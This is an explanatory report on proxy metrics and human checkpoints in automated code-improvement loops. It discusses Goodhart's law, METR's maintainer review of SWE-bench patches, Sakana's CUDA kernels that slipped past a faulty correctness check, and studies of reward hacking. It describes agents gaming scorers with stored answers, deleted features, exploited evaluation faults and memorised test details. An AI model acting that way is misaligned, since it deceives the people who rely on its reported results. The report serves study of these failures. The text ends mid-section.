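# Human checkpoints in automated code-improvement loops driven by proxy metrics

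## What an automated code-improvement loop does, and where a person can decide

An automated code-improvement loop, or improvement loop for short, is a program in which a software agent repeatedly proposes a change to some code, scores the change, and keeps or discards it. The agent consists of a large language model and a harness, which is the code that runs the model, gives it tools and memory, and records its results. Once started, the loop can run for hours or days with nobody watching.

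Much of what people want from code is hard to measure, such as whether it is correct on inputs nobody has thought of yet and whether it will be easy to change next year. So they measure a proxy, such as the number of tests passed or the running time, and the loop changes the code to improve that number. The number can improve while the code gets no better, or gets worse. One safeguard is a checkpoint, where the loop cannot proceed until a person decides.

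PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) traces the practice to mid-2025, when the developer Geoffrey Huntley wrote a short shell script that gave a coding agent the same goal on every pass. He called this the "Ralph Wiggum method". By the spring of 2026, two widely used coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, included the loop as a built-in command. In *Practical Loop Engineering* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani describes running between five and ten agents a day, watching some and leaving others alone.

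### One loop, step by step

Suppose three people maintain a small Python library that reads bank statements saved as spreadsheet files and returns a total for each month. Users complain that it is slow, so the team asks an agent to make it faster.

The agent starts by looking for a fault. It runs a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, and finds that the library decodes the date on every row from scratch, although the same few dates recur thousands of times. It writes a patch that stores each decoded date and reuses it. The harness then runs the scorer, which puts the patched library through 40 tests and, if all of them pass, times the old and new versions side by side on a sample statement of 10,000 rows. The score is one point for each percent cut from the running time. This patch scores 6.2 points, above the team's threshold of two, so the loop keeps it and merges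 it into the main version of the code. The next round starts from that faster version.

In the second round, the agent replaces one way of adding numbers with another. The tests pass, but the score is 0.4, so the loop discards the patch. The third patch is much faster, but it mishandles refunds, so one of the 40 tests fails and the loop discards that patch too. By morning the agent has completed a hundred rounds.

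Real loops vary this pattern. Osmani's earlier piece, *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (2026), describes a loop with six steps: pick a task from a list, write the code, run the checks, commit the change if they pass, mark the task as done, and reset the agent before the next task. The checks return a pass or a fail, whereas the library's scorer returns a number. The reset clears the model's working memory so that confusion from one task does not carry over into the next. Anything a later round needs must therefore be saved in files: the history of changes, a progress log, the task list, and notes on the project's conventions. A person's objection in round three affects round forty only if someone, or the agent, has written it down where the harness will load it. In the public project autoresearch, the loop tries to improve the training script of a small language model.

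Many teams also separate keeping a change from merging it. Their loop opens a pull request, which submits the change for review, and the change waits there until someone merges it.

### Target, proxy metric, scorer and threshold

The target is what the people who run the loop want from the code. For the library, that is correct monthly totals, delivered quickly, by code that three people can go on maintaining. The proxy metric is the measurable score that stands in for the target: here, the percentage cut in running time, provided that the tests pass. The scorer is everything that computes this score, which includes the 40 tests, the sample statement, the timing script, and settings such as how many times the script repeats each measurement. The threshold is the value a score must reach for a change to proceed. (Some systems turn this round and require a risk estimate to stay under a limit.)

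Keeping the four apart is useful because each can go wrong while the others are fine. The library's metric, running time, leaves out memory use and readability, so it is incomplete however carefully anyone measures it. A sensible metric can also have a poor scorer. Osmani describes an agent that measures a web page's speed only on a desktop computer and judges it to be fine, when the developer cares about phones. Even with a good metric and a good scorer, the threshold can be so low that measurement error lets useless changes pass.

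One line of instruction can set most of this at once. The Claude Code team's own example, which Osmani reproduces, is an instruction to get a home page's score on Lighthouse, an automated audit of web pages, to 90 or above and to stop after five tries. Lighthouse is the scorer, its score is the proxy metric, and 90 is the threshold. The instruction doesn't mention the target, which is presumably a page that visitors find quick and usable. According to Osmani, the component that decides whether the agent may stop checks the session transcript for the conditions the user wrote down and doesn't judge the quality of the work, so it doesn't make up for the omission.

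Practitioners know about the gap. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* describes passing tests as the proxy for code that meets its specification, and PHP Architect warns that passing tests is not the same as being a good solution. A common defence is a held-out test, a test or data set that the agent neither sees nor optimises against. The library's team might keep twenty real statements from different banks in a folder that the agent cannot open. If the score rises on the sample statement but nothing improves on the twenty, the team has some evidence of reward hacking (raising the proxy metric without a matching gain in the target). Random variation in the timings could also explain that result.

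### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any pattern found in past statistics will tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The "target" in that sentence is what this report calls the proxy metric. Before the team started its loop, a fall in the benchmark time was decent evidence that the library had improved, but it is weaker evidence after an agent has spent a night pushing that time down.

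*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. It describes a regulator who has a goal G but cannot observe it directly. The regulator therefore uses a metric M and accepts only states of the world in which M is at least c. In an improvement loop, the team is the regulator and c is the threshold.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric M equals the goal G plus a random error, a state with a high M probably has both a high G and a large error, so G will on average be lower than M suggests. For example, when a hundred patches are timed on a busy machine, part of the top scorer's lead comes from having run while the machine was quiet. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact metric. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), calls it the most benign of the four types, because the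 option with the highest score is still the best bet.

Extremal Goodhart arises when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. For example, to gain the last few points, a patch loads the whole statement into memory, which is faster for 10,000 rows but crashes on a customer's ten million. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the behaviour changes sharply as the system is pushed further, and observations from the ordinary range give little warning.

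In causal Goodhart, someone changes the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a team notices that modules with many tests have few bugs and tells the agent to add tests, and the agent adds tests that check nothing. Careful programmers had produced both the tests and the low bug count, so raising the number of tests does not reduce the number of bugs. Garrabrant's way to recognise this mechanism is to check whether the problem disappears when the team selects existing modules that have many tests instead of intervening to raise the count.

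Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with a goal of its own. An example in code is an agent, instructed only to raise the score, that writes a patch to recognise the sample statement and return a stored answer. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish an agent that already had other aims from one that pursues the metric because the regulator offers a reward for it. They call the second case a cobra effect, after the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. An improvement loop looks more like the second case, since the team gives the agent the metric as its goal.

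*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" kind is too broad to be of much use, that the regressional kind does not seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about, and, more tentatively, that defining one kind by agents and the others by statistics may have drawbacks. The categories also overlap. The patch with the stored answer manipulates the metric directly, which would also make it causal, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the kinds often occur together. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. For example, timing every patch ten times reduces the noise but does not address a stored answer.

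Gao and colleagues measured how far noise alone can explain what happens when a system optimises hard against a proxy, using written answers rather than code. A large "gold" reward model scored the answers in place of human judges, and smaller reward models trained on its scores served as proxies. The researchers optimised against a proxy either by reinforcement learning or by generating up to 60,000 answers and picking the one with the highest proxy score. With more optimisation, the gold score first rose and then fell. Normally distributed noise cannot produce that fall, because a higher proxy score would still predict a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart effects. They did not expect to capture adversarial effects, because they judged their models too weak for such strategies, and they cautioned that their curves might not hold for stronger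 models.

### How selection inflates a score

The regressional kind has simple arithmetic. Write a patch's score as p = g + e, where g is the true gain and e is measurement noise, independent of g. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The expected true gain of a patch that scores p is then

E[g | p] = p × var(g) / (var(g) + var(e)).

This holds because, for normal variables, the best estimate of g from p is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of g and p divided by the variance of p. Since the noise is independent of the gain, that covariance is var(g), and the variance of p is the sum of the variances of the gain and the noise. Gao and colleagues prove a more general version that allows nonzero means.

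If true gains and noise both have a standard deviation of one point, the fraction is one half, and a patch that scores three points has an expected true gain of 1.5 points. If the standard deviation of true gains falls to half a point and the noise stays the same, the fraction drops to one fifth and the expected true gain for the same score drops to 0.6 points. A loop may well drift from the first situation towards the second overnight, because the agent uses up the good ideas and the remaining patches differ little in their real effect, while the timing noise doesn't change.

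Assuming a mean of zero is also generous. If the average patch slows the library by one point and both standard deviations are one, the expected true improvement from a patch that scores three points is 1.0 instead of 1.5.

In the limiting case, the agent produces only edits that do nothing, such as renaming variables and rewording comments. Then var(g) and the expected gain at every score are both zero, but the scores still vary because of noise. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 standard deviations as the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws. By symmetry, half of that distance lies above the mean, so with noise of one point, the best of 100 empty edits will look about 2.5 points faster on average than the code it replaces. The best of ten will look about 1.5 points faster. This apparent gain grows slowly with the number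 of tries, reaching about 3.2 points for a thousand according to approximation formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). A blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the mistake is believing the estimate for the option that looks best, not picking that option. A team that wants to know what it has gained needs a fresh measurement. The winner of the 100 empty edits, for example, has an expected score of zero when it is timed again. Garrabrant's general recipe is to optimise against one proxy and estimate the true value with a second whose errors are independent of the first. A held-out test provides this second estimate as long as nobody uses its results to choose between patches.

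All of this assumes a normal distribution, in which very large errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, metric equals goal plus error, with other kinds of error. With normal errors, the law holds only in a weak form. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, metric and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Timing jitter may be close to normal, but occasionally a patch will break the benchmark, so that the program stops after the first row and appears 99 percent faster. Errors of that size belong to a thick tail. When a scorer can fail in this way, the highest score of the night is the one that most needs checking.

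### Why changing a threshold differs from merging a patch

With noise of one point, about 2 of the hundred empty edits pass at a threshold of two points, and about 16 pass at a threshold of one point. The table compares these with edits that do some harm and edits that do some good. Each figure follows from the normal distribution.

| True effect of each edit | Pass at two points, per 100 | Pass at one point, per 100 |
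|---|---|---|
| Slows the library by 1 point | 0.1 | 2 |
| None | 2 | 16 |
| Speeds it up by 1.5 points | 31 | 69 |

Merging one empty edit adds one useless change, which someone can later revert, and the next patch faces the same test as before. If a person instead lowers the threshold from two points to one, the new setting applies to every later edit until somebody changes it back. It lets through about 159 of every thousand empty edits, compared with about 23 under the old setting. It also inflates the reported results. If the team adds up the scores of the patches it kept, a hundred empty edits yield an apparent gain of about 24 points under the lower threshold and about 5 under the higher one, although the true gain is zero in both cases.

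A team can still have a good reason to lower the threshold. The bottom row of the table shows that a two-point threshold rejects more than two thirds of the edits that speed the library up by 1.5 points. The team could instead make the scorer less noisy. Averaging four timings of each patch halves the noise to half a point, and a one-point threshold then admits 84 in 100 of these useful edits and, again, only about 2 in 100 empty ones. This takes four times the machine time. Conversely, anyone who can cut the number of repetitions in the timing script can loosen the loop about as effectively as someone who can edit the threshold, without changing the threshold setting.

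Risk thresholds govern later changes in the same way. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), a setting of P5 means only the 5 percent of changes with the lowest predicted risk qualify, and each organisation within Meta can choose its own setting.

### Four places where a person can decide

The earliest checkpoint is the choice of metric. Before the first round, the library's team decides that running time counts, that the tests must pass, and (perhaps without noticing) that memory use does not matter. There are no patches to look at yet, so the team decides based on what it knows about its users and code. Sometimes no usable metric exists. Osmani advises against loops for work that depends on taste, and gives "keep going until this UI design is good" as an example of a goal that nobody can check.

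A person can also decide whether to change the scorer or the threshold once loops are running. The reason is often routine, such as a randomly failing test that somebody wants to delete, a new bank's format that calls for a second sample statement, or a loop that is rejecting nearly everything. These changes can be hard to distinguish from ordinary work because tests are usually in the same repository as the code they test. A single patch may speed up the date handling and also relax the test that covers it, so whoever approves the patch changes the scorer, even if they didn't mean to.

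Merging a single change is the checkpoint programmers know best. A reviewer opens the pull request, compares the old code with the new, looks at the score, and accepts or rejects the change. PHP Architect recommends keeping this step partly so that somebody still understands the code, since a loop widens the gap between what a program does and what its owners know about it. Few people who run loops read every change with equal care. Osmani is comfortable delegating documentation and test coverage checks, but watches closely when a task touches authentication, security or finance. A harness can help direct that attention by stopping the loop when a change is much larger than expected or touches critical files outside its task, as *Self-Improving Coding Agents* suggests.

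Final acceptance is the decision whether to adopt the result of a whole run. If the loop has collected its patches on a separate branch, a copy of the code kept apart from the main version, the team decides in the morning whether to merge that branch. If the loop merged each patch as it went, the team decides whether to release the morning's version or go back to the evening's. Either way, the team is judging the library as a whole and can run checks that made no sense patch by patch, such as timing the new version against the old one on the twenty held-out statements or asking whether the three maintainers can still navigate the code.

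Osmani reports a near miss at about this point. He had asked an agent to study competing products, list what his own project lacked, and prepare changes on his machine to fill the gaps. He read the research but did not look closely at the code, and almost published some of it. When he reviewed the changes, he found that they would have made the project much more complicated for its users with very little benefit. He writes that he had nearly handed over the judgement along with the task.

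## Patches that passed the tests and were refused by maintainers

A loop that fixes bugs usually uses the project's test suite as its proxy metric, so a patch counts as a fix if it passes every test. Researchers began checking such patches against stricter standards well before coding agents existed, and the early results help interpret the recent ones.

### History: program repair before language models

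GenProg, a research system for repairing C programs, ran an improvement loop years before language models could write useful code. It started from a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which failed. It then made random edits, deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same program, and scored each edited version by the tests it passed. It carried the better versions into the next round until one passed every test. In 2012 its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in programs such as PHP and Python.

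Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the 414 patches behind that result. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if the patch fixed the bug. Only 110 patches were plausible. Five were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 bugs.

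The drop from 414 to 110 came from faults in the scorer. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which normally means "no error", and not whether its output was correct. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and the scorer ran it on the patched version. If the patch made the script crash, the scorer looked at a part of the exit code that was still zero and recorded a pass. Of the 196 PHP patches, 29 were plausible. Anyone who had read the test scripts closely could have found these faults before the first run, but the correction appeared three years after the result.

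The drop from 110 to 5 came from gaps in the tests. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or inserting one early exit. Typically, only one test exercised the buggy feature, so a patch could pass every test by removing the feature. In libtiff, some patches deleted a faulty overflow check, which reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run their own code. The researchers then built a tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

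Stricter tests can block bad patches, but a loop that cannot write correct ones will then produce nothing, as happened with GenProg. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. They suggest that the edits GenProg could make rarely included a correct patch, or that its search was too close to random to find one.

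In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues used held-out tests to measure the problem in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from homework in an introductory programming class. Each program had two independent test suites, one the instructor wrote from the assignment's requirements and one the researchers generated, mostly automatically, from a model solution. GenProg and a second tool, TrpAutoRepair, searched for patches that passed the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the patched programs on the generated tests. The median patch from either tool passed 75 percent of the generated tests. When a program had passed most of its tests before patching, the tools were about as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one.

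One assignment asked for the median of three numbers. A student's program passed six of the instructor's seven tests and five of the six generated ones. This time GenProg used the generated tests to guide its repairs, and one of its patches passed all six. The patched program usually returned the third number when the second was smaller than the first, so for 6, 2 and 8 it returned 8 instead of the correct 6. Only one of the six generated tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the median. The patched program passed five of the instructor's tests, one fewer than the student's original.

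The students overfitted too. They could resubmit as often as they liked but learned only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' fixes and the tools' on the held-out tests. The programs were tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, so the 75 percent figure may not apply to large projects.

### METR's review by maintainers

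Coding agents write far better patches than GenProg did, and the standard way of scoring them has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or a missing feature. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. An automated grader then runs tests that should fail until somebody solves the issue, along with tests that should pass both before and after. The agent sees neither group, so these are held-out tests. A gap between them and human judgement therefore shows what the tests leave out even when the agent cannot tune its patch to them. (Gaps that grow as a loop optimises against visible tests are a separate problem.)

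METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports the most direct comparison so far. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on issues drawn from a pool of 95. METR's counts of test-passing patches add up to 265. The other 31 are probably patches that failed the grader, since METR had maintainers review some of those as a side check and left them out of the main analysis.

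The maintainers also reviewed 47 "golden patches", the human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch, but it acknowledges that they could have guessed from the style of the code or recognised a golden patch already in the project. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository in its historical state. It asked maintainers to accept the patch or request changes, explain any refusal, and estimate the patch's progress towards being mergeable. Because several models had attempted the same issues, a maintainer could see one issue several times. METR spread these attempts over successive rounds and found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient over time.

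The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 golden patches, or about 68 percent. METR treats this as the highest acceptance rate that good patches can reach under such a review, so it divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The grader's scores need no adjustment because every golden patch passes the grader. After the adjustment, the grader's scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7.

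The average score can be worked out by hand, because METR also gives the gap before the adjustment, 34.9 points. Let G be the average grader score and M the average percentage of issues on which maintainers accepted the patch. Then

G − M = 34.9 and G − M/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M × (1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so M is about 22.7 and G about 57.6. Out of 100 issues, the average model passed the grader on about 58, and maintainers would have merged its patches for about 23. The normalised score is 22.7/0.68 = 33.4, and 57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2, which matches the gap.

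Maintainers refused about 60 percent of the patches that passed the tests, compared with 32 percent of the golden patches. After normalisation, the refusal rate is a little over 40 percent, which METR rounds to "roughly half" in its summary.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers refuse good agent patches exactly as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they instead accepted one bad patch in ten, the share a of test-passing agent patches that are good would satisfy 0.68a + 0.10(1 − a) = 0.394, where 0.394 is the share they accepted. This gives an a of about 0.51, compared with 0.58 under METR's assumption, so normalising would make the agents look somewhat better than they were.

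### Why the maintainers refused

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. Patches with a core functionality failure did not solve the issue or had bugs of their own. Other patches solved the issue but broke something else in the project. Patches refused for code quality were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that many refusals were for functional errors rather than style. The tests were meant to catch these errors but missed them.

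The mix of reasons for refusal changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers accepted more of its patches, but they also found more core failures among the patches that had passed. With Claude 4 Opus, acceptance hardly rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the grader now passed it and were refused only for quality, which METR counts as substantial progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. A team that watched only the grader's score could not have told these changes apart.

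METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when the grader judged its patches and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. The benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR trusts the direction of this difference more than the exact values.

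### What the study leaves open

The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors normally revise a pull request after an objection. Many of the refused patches might have needed only one more round of revision. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work, and it expects that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The one-attempt limit matters less for an improvement loop that merges whatever passes the tests, because nobody sends the patch back. If the loop opens a pull request and the agent responds to the comments, METR's figures probably understate what the loop would eventually deliver.

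The review also differed from ordinary code review. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the service that automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each pull request, because the old versions of the code could not support it. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, since maintainers often refuse a fix without tests. All the patches came from one harness, and the three projects are a quarter of the projects in the benchmark.

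METR is less sure about the trend. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant only at the 10 percent level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the sign of the difference reversed. The post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and questions the line METR drew through the merge rates. Five models are too few to establish much about the trend's direction.

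The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the blinded review with models from 2026. The nearest later work is a benchmark that Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, presented in *Introducing FrontierCode* in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover scope, style and test quality as well as correctness. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, reports in *FrontierCode 1.1* that the scoring combines held-out tests with a rubric written by maintainers. The group labels FrontierCode "Not enough info". FrontierCode puts more of a maintainer's judgement into the scorer, but maintainers write the rubric before anyone has seen the patch, so a maintainer reading the finished patch can still object to something the rubric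 didn't anticipate.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Test suites can also reject correct patches. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any faults they found. At least 82 of the 138 audited problems (59.4 percent) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

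In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required implementation details that were not in the issue. One issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type annotations when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another 26, the tests required extra functionality. An issue in the mathematics library SymPy describes one missing root in a function for modular arithmetic, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three issues at once. Models often fixed the one in the description and failed on the other two. The remaining seven problems had various other faults.

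OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model fail, so choosing problems this way concentrates bad tests in the sample, and its fault rate of 59.4 percent can't be applied to the whole benchmark. If all 362 unaudited problems were sound, the benchmark's rate would be 82 in 500, or 16.4 percent, and any faults among them would raise it. An earlier review by Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems were flawed, which now looks too low, although the two groups may have used different thresholds for a serious fault.

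METR's side check seems to suggest the opposite. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 issues, and found that it had rejected a valid patch on only one issue (3.7 percent). But METR did not select those patches at random either; they came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 19 percent. OpenAI also asked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether a particular failed patch deserved merging. If a patch is wrong and the problem's tests are too, the case counts towards OpenAI's figure but not METR's.

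METR's main result counts every patch that failed the grader as a refusal. If some of those patches were good, the maintainers' scores should be higher and the gap smaller. METR got similar results when it recalculated with its 3.7 percent figure, but that correction is based on 27 issues, so the effect could be larger.

In a running loop, a test that is too narrow discards good patches, and no reviewer sees the loss because those patches never reach a pull request. Such a test can also reward memorization. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes. Reviewers can best catch such a test when someone adds it to the scorer. After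 that, someone has to examine rejected patches, which few review processes require.

### What a maintainer sees, and how reliably

A test suite checks the behaviour that somebody thought to write down. A maintainer can compare a patch with what the issue's reporter wanted, and knows which other parts of the project depend on the code and how its contributors normally write. Many of GenProg's deletions would have been obvious to a reader who knew what the missing code was for. In METR's study, maintainers used the same kind of knowledge to find bugs in patches that had passed every test.

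What people notice also depends on what they are asked. Qi and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which developers answered questions about maintaining code that GenProg had patched. They answered as accurately as they did for human-written patches and with less effort, though code with a feature missing may well be easier to maintain. The published results don't indicate whether any of the developers realised that the patches were wrong.

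Maintainers' decisions are also noisy. They refused 15 of the 47 golden patches, which their own projects had once merged. Some of those refusals may reflect standards that have risen since, or the missing automatic checks, rather than inconsistency. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, since maintainers rated the golden patches 90 percent of the way to mergeable on average and rated about 85 percent of them at 80 percent or higher. When METR applied that 80 percent threshold to the agents' patches instead of using the merge decision, the normalised scores were still roughly half of the grader's.

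The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on only 47 patches. The usual 95 percent interval around 68 percent runs from roughly 55 to 80 percent, and METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out. The average gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55 percent and about 29 points with a baseline of 80 percent, so there is still a gap, but the standard error of 2.7 understates the uncertainty in its size. The gap also varied widely by project, from 18.3 points on scikit-learn and 23.3 on Sphinx to 43.1 on pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so it is impossible to separate the project's strictness from the reviewer's.

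Because reviews are noisy, an agent can improve its chance of acceptance by resubmitting. If each review were an independent draw with the average acceptance rate of 39 percent, an agent that submitted three equally good patches for the same issue would get at least one accepted about 77 percent of the time. Real reviews are not independent, particularly when the same maintainer remembers the last attempt. Still, if a team lets an agent resubmit until a maintainer accepts a patch, the maintainer's approval becomes another proxy metric.

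Some faults are hard to see at the merge, even for a careful reader. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests in open-source projects and compared them with human ones in the same repositories. The odds that a merge later needed a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. When merged, the changes that would need fixing looked almost the same as the rest, and the clearest signal was their number of commits. The comparison is observational, so agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task.

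Claims about speed are especially hard to judge by reading code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 performance fixes that coding agents wrote and maintainers merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Many of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 of the 28 cases the researchers could check, those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was not evidence of a speedup. The researchers recommend giving maintainers a measurement they can rerun themselves before they decide.

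## Code optimised for visible tests and speed scores

The agents in METR's study had one attempt at each issue and never saw the tests that graded them. In most improvement loops, the agent can run the tests and retry as often as its budget allows. Researchers study the effect of this by giving the agent a visible score to optimise and hiding a more realistic one. They can then compare the two scores for every version of the code and find the step at which the scores diverge.

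Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, define the gap as

Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the percentage of visible tests that a program passes and s_test is the percentage of held-out tests. A program that passes 95 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 points. Speed scores allow a similar comparison: the agent sees how fast one function runs on its own, while the researchers time the whole program that uses it.

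### History: Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI presented a loop for improving GPU kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics chip. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models first translated an operation from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. The loop then generated batches of variants, compared each one's output with PyTorch's, and measured its speed. For the next batch, it showed the models up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest. The proxy metric was the speedup over PyTorch on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 such tasks.

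Sakana reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 on those tasks. For a few operations, it reported speedups of 50 or more. In its publicity, the company emphasised the extremes, promising kernels 10 to 100 times faster for common operations, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run instead of computing its own.

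The company also released more than 17,000 of the kernels, so outsiders could test them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some and found they were bogus. A memory-handling fault in the evaluation code had let them avoid the correctness check. By 24 February, Sakana had confirmed the fault, said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and apologised. The wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer* has a fuller version of the statement, in which the company thanks the reader who found the problem.

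The size of the error became clearer in September, when *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a run of its framework on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times after the researchers excluded tasks with loopholes. Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120 times, and a few results that large can distort an average. For example, if 193 tasks average 1.49 times and seven show a speedup of 50 times, the average of all 200 is about 3.2 times. The researchers also built a sturdier scorer, which tests each kernel on several input sizes and starting states and times it in more than one way.

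The speedups in Sakana's original archive look modest under a stricter review. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a search of the archive for the fastest acceptable kernel on each of 57 problems. A language model rejected kernels that gamed the tests or only called existing library functions. The 52 accepted kernels had an average speedup of 1.13, but that figure uses Sakana's own timings because nobody reran the kernels.

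The fault was in the scorer from the start, so someone reading the evaluation code carefully could have found it before the first run, as with GenProg's test scripts. The results were also a warning. A chip can do only so much arithmetic and move only so much data per second, which sets a minimum running time for each task. The 2026 study flags any kernel that appears to beat this minimum by more than 10 percent, but this catches only the crudest cases, since most of the kernels that gamed the study's tests stayed within the physical limit. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, came with sturdier tests and a guide to checking whether a claimed speedup makes sense. Before publishing the results, which was the final acceptance in this case, Sakana could have commissioned the kind of independent test that later exposed the fault.

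### Speedups that disappear in real use

Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which develops code-optimising agents. Their earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which is reprinted in full as an appendix to the SpecBench paper, measured how often a gain on the visible score carries over to real use. It used 43 tasks from KernelBench and 10 from ALE-Bench, a collection of optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing. Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) worked on each task for 100 steps, with five versions of the agent and three trials of each combination, for a total of 2,385 runs.

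On the kernel tasks, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation, while the researchers measured how fast a complete neural network trained with it. On ALE-Bench, the agent saw its score on a few test instances, and the researchers kept the full set hidden. They counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. For a kernel, this meant a speedup above 1.0 in isolation, but either a speedup of 1.0 or less or a failure in training.

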